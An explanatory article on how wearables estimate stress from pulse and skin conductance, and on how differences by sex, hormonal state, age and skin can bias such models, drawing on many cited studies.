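# Demographic differences in stress responses and bias in health sensing models

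## How a wearable estimates stress

Stress detection means estimating a person's stress from bodily signals such as the pulse or the skin's electrical conductance. Many smartwatches, fitness bands and sensor rings do this continuously and show the wearer a score. The score is an indirect measure of stress, which software computes with a statistical model that developers fitted to recordings from earlier volunteers. Developers usually use the same model for every wearer. However, some of the signals differ on average between women and men, and between people of different ages, skin tones and hormonal states, so a model that works well for one group may work less well for another.

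### The body's two responses

Psychologists have a standard mock job interview for inducing stress in the laboratory, the Trier Social Stress Test (TSST), which dates from 1993. According to *Trier Social Stress Test*, a description by TU Dresden's biopsychology group, the volunteer gets three minutes to prepare and then speaks for five minutes as a job applicant, facing two people in white lab coats who show neither approval nor disapproval. If the volunteer stops early, the panel stares in silence for about twenty seconds before asking for more. The volunteer then does mental subtraction for five minutes and must return to the starting number after every mistake.

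The body responds to stress on two timescales. In the fast response, according to *An introductory guide to conducting the Trier Social Stress Test* by Labuschagne, Grace and colleagues, the sympathetic nerves prompt the adrenal glands to release adrenaline and noradrenaline, and heart rate and blood flow rise almost at once. The parasympathetic nerves then bring the body back towards rest. In the slower response, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, activates the pituitary gland, which releases a hormone that makes the adrenal glands release cortisol. Researchers usually measure cortisol in saliva, where it peaks within 20 minutes after the stressor ends. TU Dresden puts this peak at two to three times the starting level.

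The two responses do not always occur together. About 70 to 85% of people who take the TSST have the hormonal response. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting acute stress recovery*, gave the test to 248 people and classed as non-responders those whose cortisol peaked less than 15.5% above baseline. The non-responders' heart rate and blood pressure responses were comparable to everyone else's, so a researcher who relied on cortisol alone would have missed the stress response that showed in their pulse.

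Self-reported anxiety follows yet another time course. In *Fast and slow gene expression changes in blood following acute social stress*, Grönvall, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2026) put 27 adults through the TSST. The average anxiety score rose from 35.6 to 42.6 while participants prepared for the speech. It rose only slightly further by the end of the arithmetic, and 90 minutes later it had fallen to 30.3, below where it started.

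### What the sensors pick up

Laboratories usually measure heart activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signals through electrodes on the body. The basic quantity is the interval between one beat and the next. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) calculates heart rate in beats per minute by dividing 60,000 by this interval in milliseconds. It gives the example of a typical 40-year-old at rest, whose heart would beat every 600 milliseconds, or 100 times a minute, without any nervous input. Sympathetic activity shortens the interval by 35 milliseconds and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280, which gives 845 milliseconds, or 71 beats a minute. At rest, therefore, the nervous system mostly slows the heart. A stressor can speed it up by reducing parasympathetic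 activity, increasing sympathetic activity, or both, so people with the same change in heart rate can differ in how much each contributes.

Heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between successive beats, carries some information about that mixture. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD, which researchers use as an index of parasympathetic control. *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* gives the formula as

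RMSSD = √[ (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (RRₖ − RRₖ₊₁)² ]

where N is the number of intervals, RRₖ is the k-th interval, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Take five heartbeats separated by four intervals of 800, 830, 790 and 810 milliseconds. The successive differences are 30, 40 and 20 milliseconds, their squares add up to 2,900, a third of that is about 967, and the square root is 31 milliseconds. If the same person under stress had intervals of 700, 710, 695 and 705 milliseconds, heart rate would rise from 74 to 85 beats a minute and RMSSD would fall to 12 milliseconds. Real calculations use many more beats, though 30 seconds of ECG can be enough.

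A watch relies on photoplethysmography (PPG) because it has no chest electrodes. A small lamp shines light into the skin, and a detector measures how much comes back, which varies as each pulse of blood passes. The watch uses the time between pulses in place of the time between heartbeats. Movement disturbs PPG more than ECG, which is one reason most watches also carry an accelerometer.

A wearable measures electrodermal activity (EDA) by applying a small constant voltage between two electrodes on the skin and recording the current, as *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* explains. When sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands, salty fluid fills the ducts and conductance rises, even if no sweat is visible. The signal has a slow level, which drifts over minutes to hours, and fast responses, which are brief peaks one to five seconds after a stimulus. *Short-Term Detection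 of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables* gives 0.05 microsiemens (a unit of conductance) as the usual minimum for a fast response. It also notes that EDA is sensitive but not specific, because exercise, anticipation and habituation all alter it.

Consumer devices measure only part of this list. *Generalizable Machine Learning for Stress Monitoring from Wearable Devices* (Vos, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) tabulates the sensors in 17 wearables released up to 2023. Nearly all recorded heart rate or pulse. Fewer recorded EDA, which the Fitbit Sense 2 measures, for example, but the Apple Watch 7 does not. None measured cortisol, which Vos and colleagues call the gold standard for assessing stress. Researchers normally use cortisol as a laboratory reference. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, volunteers chewed a cotton swab for a minute to give each sample, and a laboratory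 then analysed the saliva. A watch's stress score is therefore based almost entirely on the fast nervous response.

### From raw signal to score

*Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* (Uendes, 2026) describes the remaining steps in unusual detail. The data came from 127 healthy people in the Netherlands, 71 female and 56 male, with an average age of 23. They did mental arithmetic, reasoning puzzles and a reaction-time task, and waited to sing in front of others. They also sat, stood, walked, washed dishes and vacuumed. The study used ECG recordings, but most of the steps would be the same for a watch.

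The first step is to clean the signal. Uendes filtered out slow drift and 50-hertz mains interference, discarded poor-quality stretches, and dropped any window with an average heart rate outside 40 to 220 beats a minute. In wrist devices, arm movement also causes artefacts, and *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* describes using acceleration data to find and remove them.

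Uendes then cut the cleaned signal into 30-second windows, starting a new one every ten seconds, and computed 55 features for each of the 31,408 windows. The features included average heart rate, RMSSD and several measures of how irregular the rhythm was. Longer windows give steadier features but delay the warning. Doubling the length to 60 seconds improved the results modestly.

A classifier uses the features to estimate the probability that the window belongs to a period of stress. Uendes fitted two classifiers to data from 75 people, and they performed almost equally well. One was logistic regression and the other was XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. A threshold then converts the probability into a yes or no, and Uendes chose the one that best balanced detections and false alarms in 26 other people. A commercial product shows the result as a number or a coloured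 band in an app. Outsiders can seldom check how it was calculated because, as Vos and colleagues note, consumer brands generally do not let researchers extract the raw sensor recordings.

Sensitivity is the share of stressed periods that the model detects, and specificity is the share of unstressed periods that it leaves unflagged. On 26 people whose data had not been used to fit the model or choose the threshold, XGBoost reached a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.51. In a day of 100 windows, ten of them stressful, the model would catch eight and raise about 44 false alarms, so roughly one alert in six would be correct. Walking and housework caused many of the false alarms, with a specificity of only 0.42. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the real stress.

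### What the model learns to predict

During training, developers supply the model with answers, called labels, and two kinds are common. The first is based on the task, so every window of data recorded during an arithmetic task is labeled as stress for every participant. The second is the person's own stress rating, which researchers often collect through questions on a phone during ordinary days.

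Task labels are easy to collect and uniform, but they are accurate only if the task stressed everyone. Uendes used them and lists this as a limitation. Its volunteers rated their mood after each condition, but those ratings were not used in the labels. Rest periods after a stressful task were also labeled unstressed, although the body needs time to settle. Self-ratings are closer to what most wearers would mean by stress, but they depend on memory and on willingness to report stress, and groups can differ in these too.

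How well a model detects stress also depends on the tasks used to train it. Uendes withheld one stressor at a time from training and then tested whether the model recognised it. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random stressed window above a random unstressed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. XGBoost scored 0.56 on the wait before singing, the most social of the tasks, while a model trained on that stressor alone reached 0.76. So the heart did respond to the prospect of singing, but the pattern learned from the other tasks did not carry over to it.

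### One model for everyone, or one adjusted to the person

Uendes built a generic model, with the same parameters and threshold for every user, and scaled the features by the average and spread of the whole training group. This approach can misjudge people whose resting heart rates differ. For example, if one person's heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and another's 78, and stress adds 12 beats to each, their stress reactivity (the change from rest to stress) is identical. But a crude detector that flags anything above 75 would always miss the first person's stress and would flag the second person even at rest.

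A personalised model uses data from the individual user. Developers can subtract the user's resting level, or retrain part of the model on a few recordings that the user has labelled. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) tests a method that avoids the labelling. For each new 60-second window, the system searches the user's own history for similar stretches of signal and uses them to adjust its prediction. On WESAD, a widely used public dataset of 15 people, this raised accuracy by 3.92% over a comparison model without the adjustment. The gain and the sample are both small, and the experiment does not measure the full benefit of personalising, because the comparison model also used signals standardised within each person.

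A generic model has to work on people it wasn't trained on. In leave-one-subject-out testing, researchers train the model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person in the study. Splitting the windows at random is a much easier test, because the same person appears in both the training and test data, and neighbouring windows may share most of their data. In *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025), a study of 24 people, accuracy was 12 percentage points lower under leave-one-subject-out testing, at 65.3%. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) reports leave-one-subject-out averages of 0.71, 0.63 and 0.50 on three datasets, also well below the results of an ordinary split.

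Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages. Among the 24 people, it ranged from 38.9%, worse than a coin toss, to 93.5%. This range alone does not show bias against any group, because one would also need to know whether the people with poor results had something in common, such as their age or sex.

### Sex, gender and where a group difference can enter

Sex is a biological category, while gender covers both a social category and a person's own identity. Hormones and body size belong to sex, but how readily people admit to stress may depend more on gender. Most datasets cannot separate the two because they hold a single field with two options, and a finding about "women" in this literature usually rests on that field. Researchers also use the terms loosely. TU Dresden, for example, attributes a difference in cortisol to gender and, in the next sentence, suggests sex hormones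 as the explanation.

Differences between groups can affect a stress estimate through the signal, the label or the model. The signal may differ because groups respond differently to the same stressor, or because a sensor reads one kind of skin less well than another. Two groups may also rate the same experience differently, and a model fitted to those ratings will reproduce the gap. A single set of model parameters may work best for the group that supplied most of the training data; in WESAD, 12 of the 15 people are men. Uendes raises the possibility, so far untested, that scaling everyone by the group average produces more false alarms for people with a high resting heart rate or low HRV.

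None of these differences implies the others. A model that works from each person's own baseline can be equally accurate for two groups with different resting heart rates. A model can also be less accurate for one of two groups whose bodies respond alike if the groups' labels differ.

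## Cortisol and heart responses to stress in women and men

After a stressful speech, cortisol rises more in men than in women on average. This is probably the best-documented sex difference in the stress response. Findings about the heart are less consistent, which is a problem for wearables because a watch records the pulse and cannot measure cortisol.

### Cortisol after the mock interview

The main figures come from Gu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of salivary cortisol responses in the Trier Social Stress Test*. They gathered 65 articles covering 76 groups of volunteers, or sub-studies, and 5,171 people with an average age of about 24. Everyone took the TSST in the afternoon and gave saliva before and after it. For each sub-study, Gu and colleagues calculated

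standardised rise = (mean at peak − mean at baseline) / √[(SD²peak + SD²baseline) / 2]

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people in the group vary. A value of 1 means that average cortisol rose by one standard deviation. The pooled rise was 1.11 in men and 0.54 in women. In ordinary units, men went from 8.6 to 17.2 nanomoles per litre and women from 7.1 to 10.9, so men's cortisol roughly doubled while women's rose by about half.

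Each sub-study tested only men (48 sub-studies) or only women (28), so the comparison is between studies. If the laboratories that tested men used sterner panels, the gap would partly reflect that. At most 11 of the 65 articles could have supplied both a male and a female group, and the analysis did not pair those groups. Results also varied across sub-studies far more than chance would explain. An earlier meta-analysis, *Sex Differences in Salivary Cortisol Reactivity to the Trier Social Stress Test* (Liu, Ein and colleagues, 2017), also found higher cortisol in men, both at the peak and during recovery.

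Missing studies are a more serious concern. Researchers tend not to publish small experiments with weak results, which inflates the published average. Gu and colleagues used trim-and-fill, a method that adds estimates for studies that seem to be missing, based on gaps in the scatter of published results. It added 32 studies and cut the overall rise, for both sexes together, from 0.93 to 0.55. Gu and colleagues consider this difference not significant and see no considerable publication bias. That is hard to accept, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.82 to 1.04 and 0.41 to 0.70) do not overlap. However, trim-and-fill can overcorrect when true effects differ between studies, and this analysis combined male and female groups, whose true responses seem to differ.

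Gu and colleagues did not report the correction separately for each sex, so their paper doesn't show how much of the gap would remain after it. The direction of the difference is probably reliable, but the two-to-one ratio is much less so.

### Sex hormones, the pill and menopause

The average for women combines people in different hormonal states. In the follicular phase of the menstrual cycle, from the start of a period to ovulation, oestrogen rises. In the luteal phase, from ovulation to the next period, progesterone is high as well. Oral contraceptives suppress this cycle and supply synthetic hormones. After menopause, the ovaries produce very little oestrogen.

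Kirschbaum, Kudielka and colleagues (1999), in *Impact of Gender, Menstrual Cycle Phase, and Oral Contraceptives*, compared salivary cortisol responses to stress in 81 adults, 20 of them men. Women in the luteal phase had responses similar to men's. Women in the follicular phase and women on the pill had smaller responses.

The smaller rise in salivary cortisol among pill users may have little to do with how stressed they were. Pill users have more corticosteroid-binding globulin, a blood protein that attaches to cortisol. Saliva contains only unattached cortisol, so a saliva test can show a small rise even if the adrenal glands released a normal amount. Unattached cortisol is the biologically active part, so the smaller rise does matter for the body, but it isn't good evidence that the brain registered less stress.

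The effects of sex and contraceptive use on stress responses are easily confused, as one result shows. In *Sex-specific interaction between cortisol and striato-limbic responses to psychosocial stress*, Henze, Konzok and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 67 students as they did arithmetic and rotated figures in their heads while a panel gave disapproving feedback over live video. Cortisol rose by at least 1.5 nanomoles per litre, the study's threshold for a response, in 28 of the 36 men (78%) but only 10 of the 31 women (32%).

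Henze and colleagues recruited only women who were taking oral contraceptives, 31 in all, to avoid variation over the menstrual cycle. This is a reasonable choice for a brain-imaging study, but the experiment therefore compares men with pill users and cannot separate the effect of sex from that of the pill. Heart rate, which they recorded with an optical sensor on the finger, rose under stress, and neither heart rate nor mood differed detectably between the sexes. Measuring cortisol alone would therefore have missed the stress response in two thirds of the women.

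The share of women who respond to a stressor depends on which groups of women a laboratory tests. Suppose it tests 50 women in the luteal phase, who respond at the men's rate of 78%, and 50 pill users, who respond at 32%. It will report that 55% of women are responders, which is not the rate in either group. A laboratory that tests a higher proportion of pill users will report a lower figure and may conclude that its stressor was weaker. Gu and colleagues could not check for this because most of the studies they pooled had not collected hormonal information.

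There is less evidence on menopause. Gu and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Kajantie and Phillips, which concluded that women have weaker cortisol responses than men of the same age between puberty and menopause. Gu and colleagues could not test the part about menopause with their own data, since most of their participants were in their twenties.

Oestrogen may also affect the heart. *The Female Heart* (Adjei, Xue and Mandic, 2018) summarises two lines of evidence. Among rats without ovaries, stress raised heart rate less in those given oestrogen. In day-long recordings from 135 women and 141 men, the slower waves of HRV were stronger in men than in women under 40, but not significantly stronger than in women over 40. Adjei and colleagues read this as a sign that oestrogen strengthens parasympathetic control until menopause. The age split is a crude test, because most women reach menopause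 about ten years after 40 and older women differ from younger ones in much more than oestrogen.

### The heart at rest

Sex differences at rest are easier to establish than sex differences in response to stress, and the samples are far larger. *Sex differences in healthy human heart rate variability* (Koenig and Thayer, 2016) pooled 172 studies with 63,612 participants, about half of them female. Women's hearts beat faster on average than men's, and the intervals between their beats varied less overall.

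The pattern changes when researchers split HRV by frequency. High-frequency variation (0.15 to 0.4 hertz) follows the rhythm of breathing and comes mainly from the parasympathetic nerves. The origin of low-frequency variation (0.04 to 0.15 hertz) is disputed. Koenig and Thayer found more high-frequency and less low-frequency power in women. This suggests more parasympathetic activity, which slows the heart, yet women had a faster pulse. Something else, perhaps the smaller average size of women's hearts, probably accounts for the faster rate.

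*The effect of paired associative stimulation with a high-intensity cortical component*, a small brain stimulation experiment, shows the same pattern. Women's hearts averaged 69.2 beats a minute and men's 62.5. High-frequency power was about 50% higher in the women, but RMSSD did not differ significantly.

The sex difference in heart rate appears before adulthood. *A Meta-Analysis on Sex Differences in Resting-State Vagal Activity* covers children and adolescents, and in eight studies with 2,761 girls and 2,567 boys, the girls' hearts beat faster by a quarter of a standard deviation. Adult oestrogen levels are therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference.

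Whether women have higher HRV than men depends on the measure and the length of the recording. *Resting State Heart Rate Variability in Depression* (Van Assche and Schiweck, 2026) reports 24-hour recordings in which men had longer intervals between beats (a standardised difference of 0.57), more overall variability (0.56) and slightly higher RMSSD (0.18). The RMSSD difference is in the opposite direction to the high-frequency result in Koenig and Thayer, although both measures are supposed to reflect the activity of the same nerves. Koenig and Thayer found that age, control of breathing and recording length affected their results. A day-long recording also includes sleep, exercise and work, so it does not really measure rest.

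### How much the heart reacts

*A tale of two mechanisms* (Brindle, Ginty and colleagues, 2014) provides the broadest evidence on stress reactivity, pooling 186 laboratory studies of psychological stress. Heart rate rose by 1.02 standard deviations on average. RMSSD fell by 0.58 and breathing-related heart rate variability by 0.53, which indicates that parasympathetic control weakened, as expected.

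Men had larger rises in blood pressure and sympathetic activity than women. Brindle and colleagues measured sympathetic activity from adrenaline and noradrenaline in the blood and from the pre-ejection period, the short delay between the heart's electrical signal and the moment the heart pumps out blood. They report no sex difference in how heart rate or the parasympathetic measures responded. The clearest differences in reactivity are therefore in quantities that a watch cannot get from pulse timing, which is reassuring for anyone building a detector from heart rate alone.

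It is not conclusive, however. Brindle and colleagues included only studies in which the stressor significantly raised heart rate or blood pressure, so they left out the experiments with the weakest responses. An average across many kinds of task can also hide differences that run in opposite directions, as they do across individual experiments.

Adjei and colleagues found a much larger heart rate response in men than in women. Ten men and ten women, all of the women in the follicular phase, sat at rest for 15 minutes and then competed in mental arithmetic for 15 minutes, each against an opponent of the same sex and similar ability. Median heart rate rose by 13% in the men and 5% in the women. Every man's heart rate rose by at least 11%, while the women's changes ranged from a 7% fall to a 13% rise.

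*Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 women and 24 men. On one visit, volunteers stood on a trapdoor that could open at any moment and twice dropped them 75 centimetres. On another, they held one hand in ice water for up to four minutes in front of a camera and two stern observers. Heart rate increased in both sexes, but more in women. Cortisol and self-reported stress did not differ significantly between the sexes.

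*Cortisol levels and perceived stress in emergency call operators* reports that women's heart rates rose over successive hours of a shift, while men's did not change significantly. Field data like these are closer than laboratory data to what a watch records, but they can't separate the effects of stress from those of fatigue, caffeine or movement.

HRV results are even harder to reconcile. In the arithmetic contest, high-frequency power fell by 34% in men and rose by 16% in women, while low-frequency power rose by 5% in men and fell by 4% in women. Mohammadi, Emamgoli and colleagues (2019), in *The persistent effect of acute psychosocial stress on heart rate variability*, gave the TSST to 23 men and a smaller group of women. The ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power rose only in the women, nearly the opposite of the arithmetic contest result, and cortisol rose only in the men.

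### Why the studies disagree

One popular explanation is the type of stressor. The TSST uses a speech and arithmetic to test achievement. A 2002 experiment by Stroud, Salovey and Epel found that men had the larger cortisol response to achievement challenges, and psychologists have since proposed that women respond more to social rejection. If that is right, the TSST exaggerates men's general reactivity, and a stress model trained on arithmetic tasks would represent men's typical stressor better than women's.

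Gu and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing the usual job interview with other speech topics, such as defending oneself against an accusation of shoplifting or introducing oneself to new classmates. They found no significant interaction between topic and sex, but this is weak evidence against the idea because only five of the 76 sub-studies used another topic. The interaction estimate was 0.23, with an interval from −0.56 to 1.01. The sex gap is about half a standard deviation, so the interval is wide enough to allow the gap to double or reverse with other topics. Every volunteer also still had to perform in front of a panel and do arithmetic, so none of the alternatives really tested rejection.

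Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Social conflict imagery induces stress, social and physical pain*, used a stressor less like an exam. They showed 35 women and 30 men, with an average age of 49, three minutes of photographs of men and women glaring at each other. High-frequency power fell overall. Women had a larger share of high-frequency variation than men, but this matches the resting pattern in Koenig and Thayer, so it may not be a sex difference in reactivity. The trapdoor and ice water experiments don't settle the question either, because they used physical threats, and climbing back onto a platform after a fall also raises the pulse.

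Hormonal state and fitness also complicate comparisons between women and men. Adjei and colleagues tested women only in the follicular phase, when high oestrogen might reduce the heart's response. Wang and colleagues excluded women who were menstruating but otherwise did not select by phase. Parasympathetic control tends to be lower in the days before a period than earlier in the cycle, so two samples of women can differ even at rest. Such variation has led some researchers to train classifiers separately by sex or cycle phase. Fitter people have slower resting hearts and, in many studies though not all, smaller stress responses. Adjei and colleagues matched opponents for mathematical ability but do not report matching men and women for fitness.

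A more basic problem with the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues is that the women started with much higher cortisol than the men, averaging 15.7 nanomoles per litre against 3.0. The researchers tested everyone between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., when cortisol is usually low, yet the women's average was well above the test kit's normal daytime range. Cortisol tended to rise less in people who started with high levels, so the women's flat response may reflect their starting level more than their sex. The paper also gives the number of women inconsistently, as 10 and as 12.

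Researchers once treated low-frequency HRV power, and its ratio to high-frequency power, as a gauge of sympathetic activity. Many now reject this because, as Van Assche and Schiweck explain, low-frequency waves largely reflect the reflex that stabilises blood pressure, and both branches of the autonomic nervous system probably contribute to them. A rise in the ratio therefore does not prove greater sympathetic arousal in either sex.

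Expressing power as a share of the total can also mislead, because a fall in one part raises the share of the other. If a person has 600 units each of low-frequency and high-frequency power, and stress halves the high-frequency power to 300, the low-frequency share rises from 50% to 67% even though low-frequency power has not changed. Choi and colleagues observed a very similar pattern, with high-frequency power falling and absolute low-frequency power unchanged. Adjei and colleagues also analysed shares, so their finding that low-frequency power moved in opposite directions in women and men may partly repeat the high-frequency result.

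Heart rate variability (HRV) results also depend on breathing and on when and how long heartbeats are recorded. High-frequency variation follows the breath, and speaking alters breathing, so a speech task and a silent one can give different results in the same person. In *Heart Rate Variability during acute psychosocial stress*, Brugnera, Zarbo and colleagues gave 60 adults verbal and non-verbal stressors and took breathing into account. Women had lower HRV than men both at rest and under stress. Mohammadi and colleagues did not measure breathing, and they recorded only two minutes of heartbeats at a time, after the stressor instead of during it. Adjei and colleagues give five minutes as the recommended minimum for frequency analysis.

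*Neurocardiac signatures of acute mental stress* (Wriessnegger, Lorenzer and Kostoglou, 2025) tracked heart rate around each answer in a timed arithmetic task with office noise and negative feedback. Heart rate fell briefly as people responded, then rose again. The dip came earlier and lasted longer in the 12 men, while the 13 women had larger but shorter swings when they answered slowly. A detector that averages heart rate over 30 or 60 seconds would blur most of these differences.

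Small samples alone could produce much of the disagreement. With ten people in each group, the standard error of a standardised difference is about √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.45. If men's heart rates truly rose by 0.5 standard deviations more than women's, experiments of this size would usually give estimates between −0.4 and 1.4, so some would find the larger rise in women. With 24 in each group, the range narrows to roughly −0.1 to 1.1. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 four times out of five requires about 64 women and 64 men, more than in any single experiment on heart reactivity described here.

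In the arithmetic contest, the men's changes in the high-frequency measure ranged from −40% to −30% and the women's from +7% to +34%, a difference that chance does not easily explain. But if women and men in general differed that much, Brindle and colleagues should have seen it across dozens of studies, and they did not. Most likely, something about this task or these 20 people was unusual. For a watch that relies on heart rate and RMSSD, it is sensible to start by assuming that women and men differ at rest and that any average difference in reactivity is small or depends on the situation.

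### How far women and men overlap

Psychologists conventionally call a standardised difference of 0.5 medium. If two groups follow bell curves of the same width whose averages lie half a standard deviation apart, the curves share about 80% of their area. They cross midway between the averages, 0.25 standard deviations from each, so the shared area is twice the part of a bell curve that lies more than 0.25 standard deviations below its average, or 2 × 0.401.

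A randomly chosen person of the sex with the higher average has a higher measurement than a randomly chosen person of the other sex 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. About 31% of the sex with the lower average are above the other's average. A guess at a person's sex from the measurement alone, using the best possible cut-off, would be right 60% of the time.

The same calculation gives a sense of scale for the resting differences above:

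| Measure | Standardised difference | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSSD over 24 hours (men higher) | 0.18 | 93% | 55% |
| Resting heart rate in children and adolescents (girls higher) | 0.25 | 90% | 57% |
| Illustrative medium difference | 0.50 | 80% | 64% |
| Interval between beats over 24 hours (men longer) | 0.57 | 78% | 66% |

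These percentages assume bell curves of equal width. Real data depart from that, especially cortisol data, because a few people have very large rises. The gap between Gu and colleagues' figures of 1.11 and 0.54 also can't be converted directly into 78% overlap, because they divided by the spread of cortisol levels rather than the spread of individual rises.

Sex is therefore a poor guide to any one person's heart rate or HRV. But a group difference can still be harmful when the groups overlap heavily, because the relative difference between them is largest at the extremes. If the group averages differ by 0.5 standard deviations, about 16% of the higher group exceed a cut-off one standard deviation above that group's average, compared with only 7% of the lower group.

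## Skin conductance, optical pulse sensing, and differences by age, race and skin tone

A watch detects the heartbeat through the skin, and some watches also measure skin conductance, so both readings depend on the wearer's skin as well as on the heart and nerves. Men's skin usually conducts electricity better than women's, and in several American studies Black participants' skin conducted less well than White participants'. These differences are mostly in the level of conductance, and the evidence that the groups react differently to stress is much weaker.

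### How sweat changes conductance

Each filled sweat duct gives the current a path through the dry outer layer of the skin, according to *Disturbances in Electrodermal Activity Recordings Due to Different Noises in the Environment*. The paths run in parallel, so their conductances add. If two people's nerves are equally active but one has twice as many working glands under the electrodes, that person's reading will rise by about twice as much.

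The position of the electrodes matters for the same reason. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* reviews 30 studies that measured EDA. Seventeen used wristbands with electrodes on the underside of the wrist, and only six of the others measured at the fingers or hand, where sweat glands are denser and the signal is generally better. Most of the group differences below were measured on the hands, so they may be larger or smaller on a watch.

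Sweating is also one of the body's first responses to heat, and it often begins before a person feels uncomfortable, so a stress detector can misclassify heat as stress. External moisture also affects conductance. In *Gender differences in the effects of skin hydration on electrodermal activity measurements*, Youssif and Bari (2025) put 0.2 grams of moist gel on volunteers' hands, and conductance rose in both sexes. Earlier experiments found that heavy moistening can shrink the fast responses because swollen skin blocks the sweat ducts, but this small amount of gel did not. Youssif and Bari also list humidity, noise, speech, deep breaths and the type of electrode gel among the factors that alter EDA.

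### Women and men

Patel, Dixit and Bhagat (2025), in *Autonomic arousal to emojis*, measured EDA on the palms of 50 men and 50 women during an emotional Stroop task. Volunteers had to name the expression on an emoji and ignore an emotional word printed above its eyes. The word matched the face in one block and conflicted with it in another, while a neutral block used plain yellow circles. Men's average skin conductance was 1.7 to 1.9 times women's in every block.

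Whether men also reacted more depends on the arithmetic. Between the neutral block and the mismatched one, average conductance rose by 8.5 microsiemens in men and 5.3 in women, and the sex difference in this rise was significant. In percentage terms, the group averages rose by 84% and 99%, and Patel and colleagues judged the percentage changes similar in the two sexes. A simple model explains how both results can be true. Suppose that

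conductance = k × a

where a is how strongly the nerves activate the sweat glands and k is a constant for that person's skin, which depends on things like the number of glands. If activation goes from a₀ at rest to a₁ under stress, subtracting the resting level gives k(a₁ − a₀), which still depends on the skin. Dividing by the resting level gives a₁/a₀, which does not. A detector that subtracts each wearer's resting level could therefore still register a larger reaction in men whose nerves responded no more than women's.

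Division isn't always the right correction, however. External moisture can add conductance unrelated to nerve activity. If stress raises a person's conductance from 5 to 10 microsiemens, it rises by 100%. If damp skin adds 5 microsiemens throughout, the same reaction raises it from 10 to 15, or only 50%. A developer would need to know why two people's levels differ before choosing how to adjust for the difference.

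Resting skin conductance can differ as much by place as by sex. Martínez, Franco-Chaves and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic Differences in Physiological Responses to Fear Conditioned Stimuli*, tested 39 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and 39 White non-Hispanic people in Boston. In fear conditioning, volunteers learn that one picture predicts a mild electric shock and another does not. Men had higher resting levels than women in both cities, but the Puerto Rican women's average was almost identical to the Boston men's. Martínez and colleagues suggest that Puerto Rico's humid air may explain San Juan's higher levels. Since every Puerto Rican volunteer was in San Juan, the experiment cannot separate the effects of ethnicity and climate.

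| Average skin conductance level, in microsiemens | Men | Women | Men ÷ women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, neutral block | 10.16 | 5.33 | 1.9 |
| Patel and colleagues, word matches face | 16.52 | 9.46 | 1.7 |
| Patel and colleagues, word contradicts face | 18.65 | 10.63 | 1.8 |
| Martínez and colleagues, San Juan, before the task | 7.55 | 4.34 | 1.7 |
| Martínez and colleagues, Boston, before the task | 4.38 | 2.17 | 2.0 |

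Responses to the shock did not differ significantly by sex or city. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers chose their own shock strength, and Boston women chose weaker shocks than Boston men. In later phases, men responded more than women to the picture that had predicted the shock. That difference remained after Martínez and colleagues subtracted the responses each person had shown before the first shock. But because they subtracted these responses instead of dividing by them, a difference in skin alone could have produced the result.

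Youssif and Bari tested whether skin moisture accounts for the sex difference in skin conductance level. They gave 30 men and 30 women four brief stimuli, including a subtraction task and a frightening photograph, first on normal skin and then with a moisturizing gel. Men's level was significantly higher on normal skin (p = 0.0037), but the gap was no longer significant with the gel (p = 0.087). Youssif and Bari conclude that hydration does not contribute to the sex difference. That doesn't follow, because if men's skin had been moister to begin with, moistening everyone's skin would be expected to narrow the gap. The narrowing could also be due to chance, since they did not test directly whether the gap had changed, or to session order, since the gel session always came second. The size of the fast conductance responses differed significantly between the sexes only for a deep breath on normal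 skin.

Other experiments have found no difference, or the reverse. Cohen, Punski-Hoogervorst and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion, attention and stress regulation as markers of resilience*, played sudden loud noises to Israeli combat soldiers and found no significant sex difference in conductance level. Men responded more strongly to the first noise, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 17 men and 38 women had usable EDA data, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Pre-Learning Stress That Is Temporally Removed from Acquisition Impairs Fear Learning* tested about 200 people and found larger responses in women than in men, although sex accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Rosenbaum, Bui and colleagues (2015), in *Demographic factors predict magnitude of conditioned fear*, found that, among 222 people, women's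 responses to the threatening and safe pictures differed less than men's did. Age, sex and other demographic factors explained little of the variation between people.

Men's higher level on the palm is thus fairly well established, while the direction of any difference in response varies with the experiment.

### People whose skin barely responds

Some people have almost no measurable skin response. Psychologists call people "non-responders" if their skin does not react to the stimuli at all, and "non-learners" if it does not react more to a threatening picture than to a safe one. According to *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions*, laboratories often exclude both groups.

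The losses can be large and differ between groups. *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression* recorded EDA from 41 patients and 44 healthy volunteers and excluded anyone whose responses failed to exceed 0.01 microsiemens in more than half of the trials. That removed 19 patients (46%) and 31 healthy volunteers (70%), leaving 35 of the 85 people for the main analysis. The study analysed the excluded people separately.

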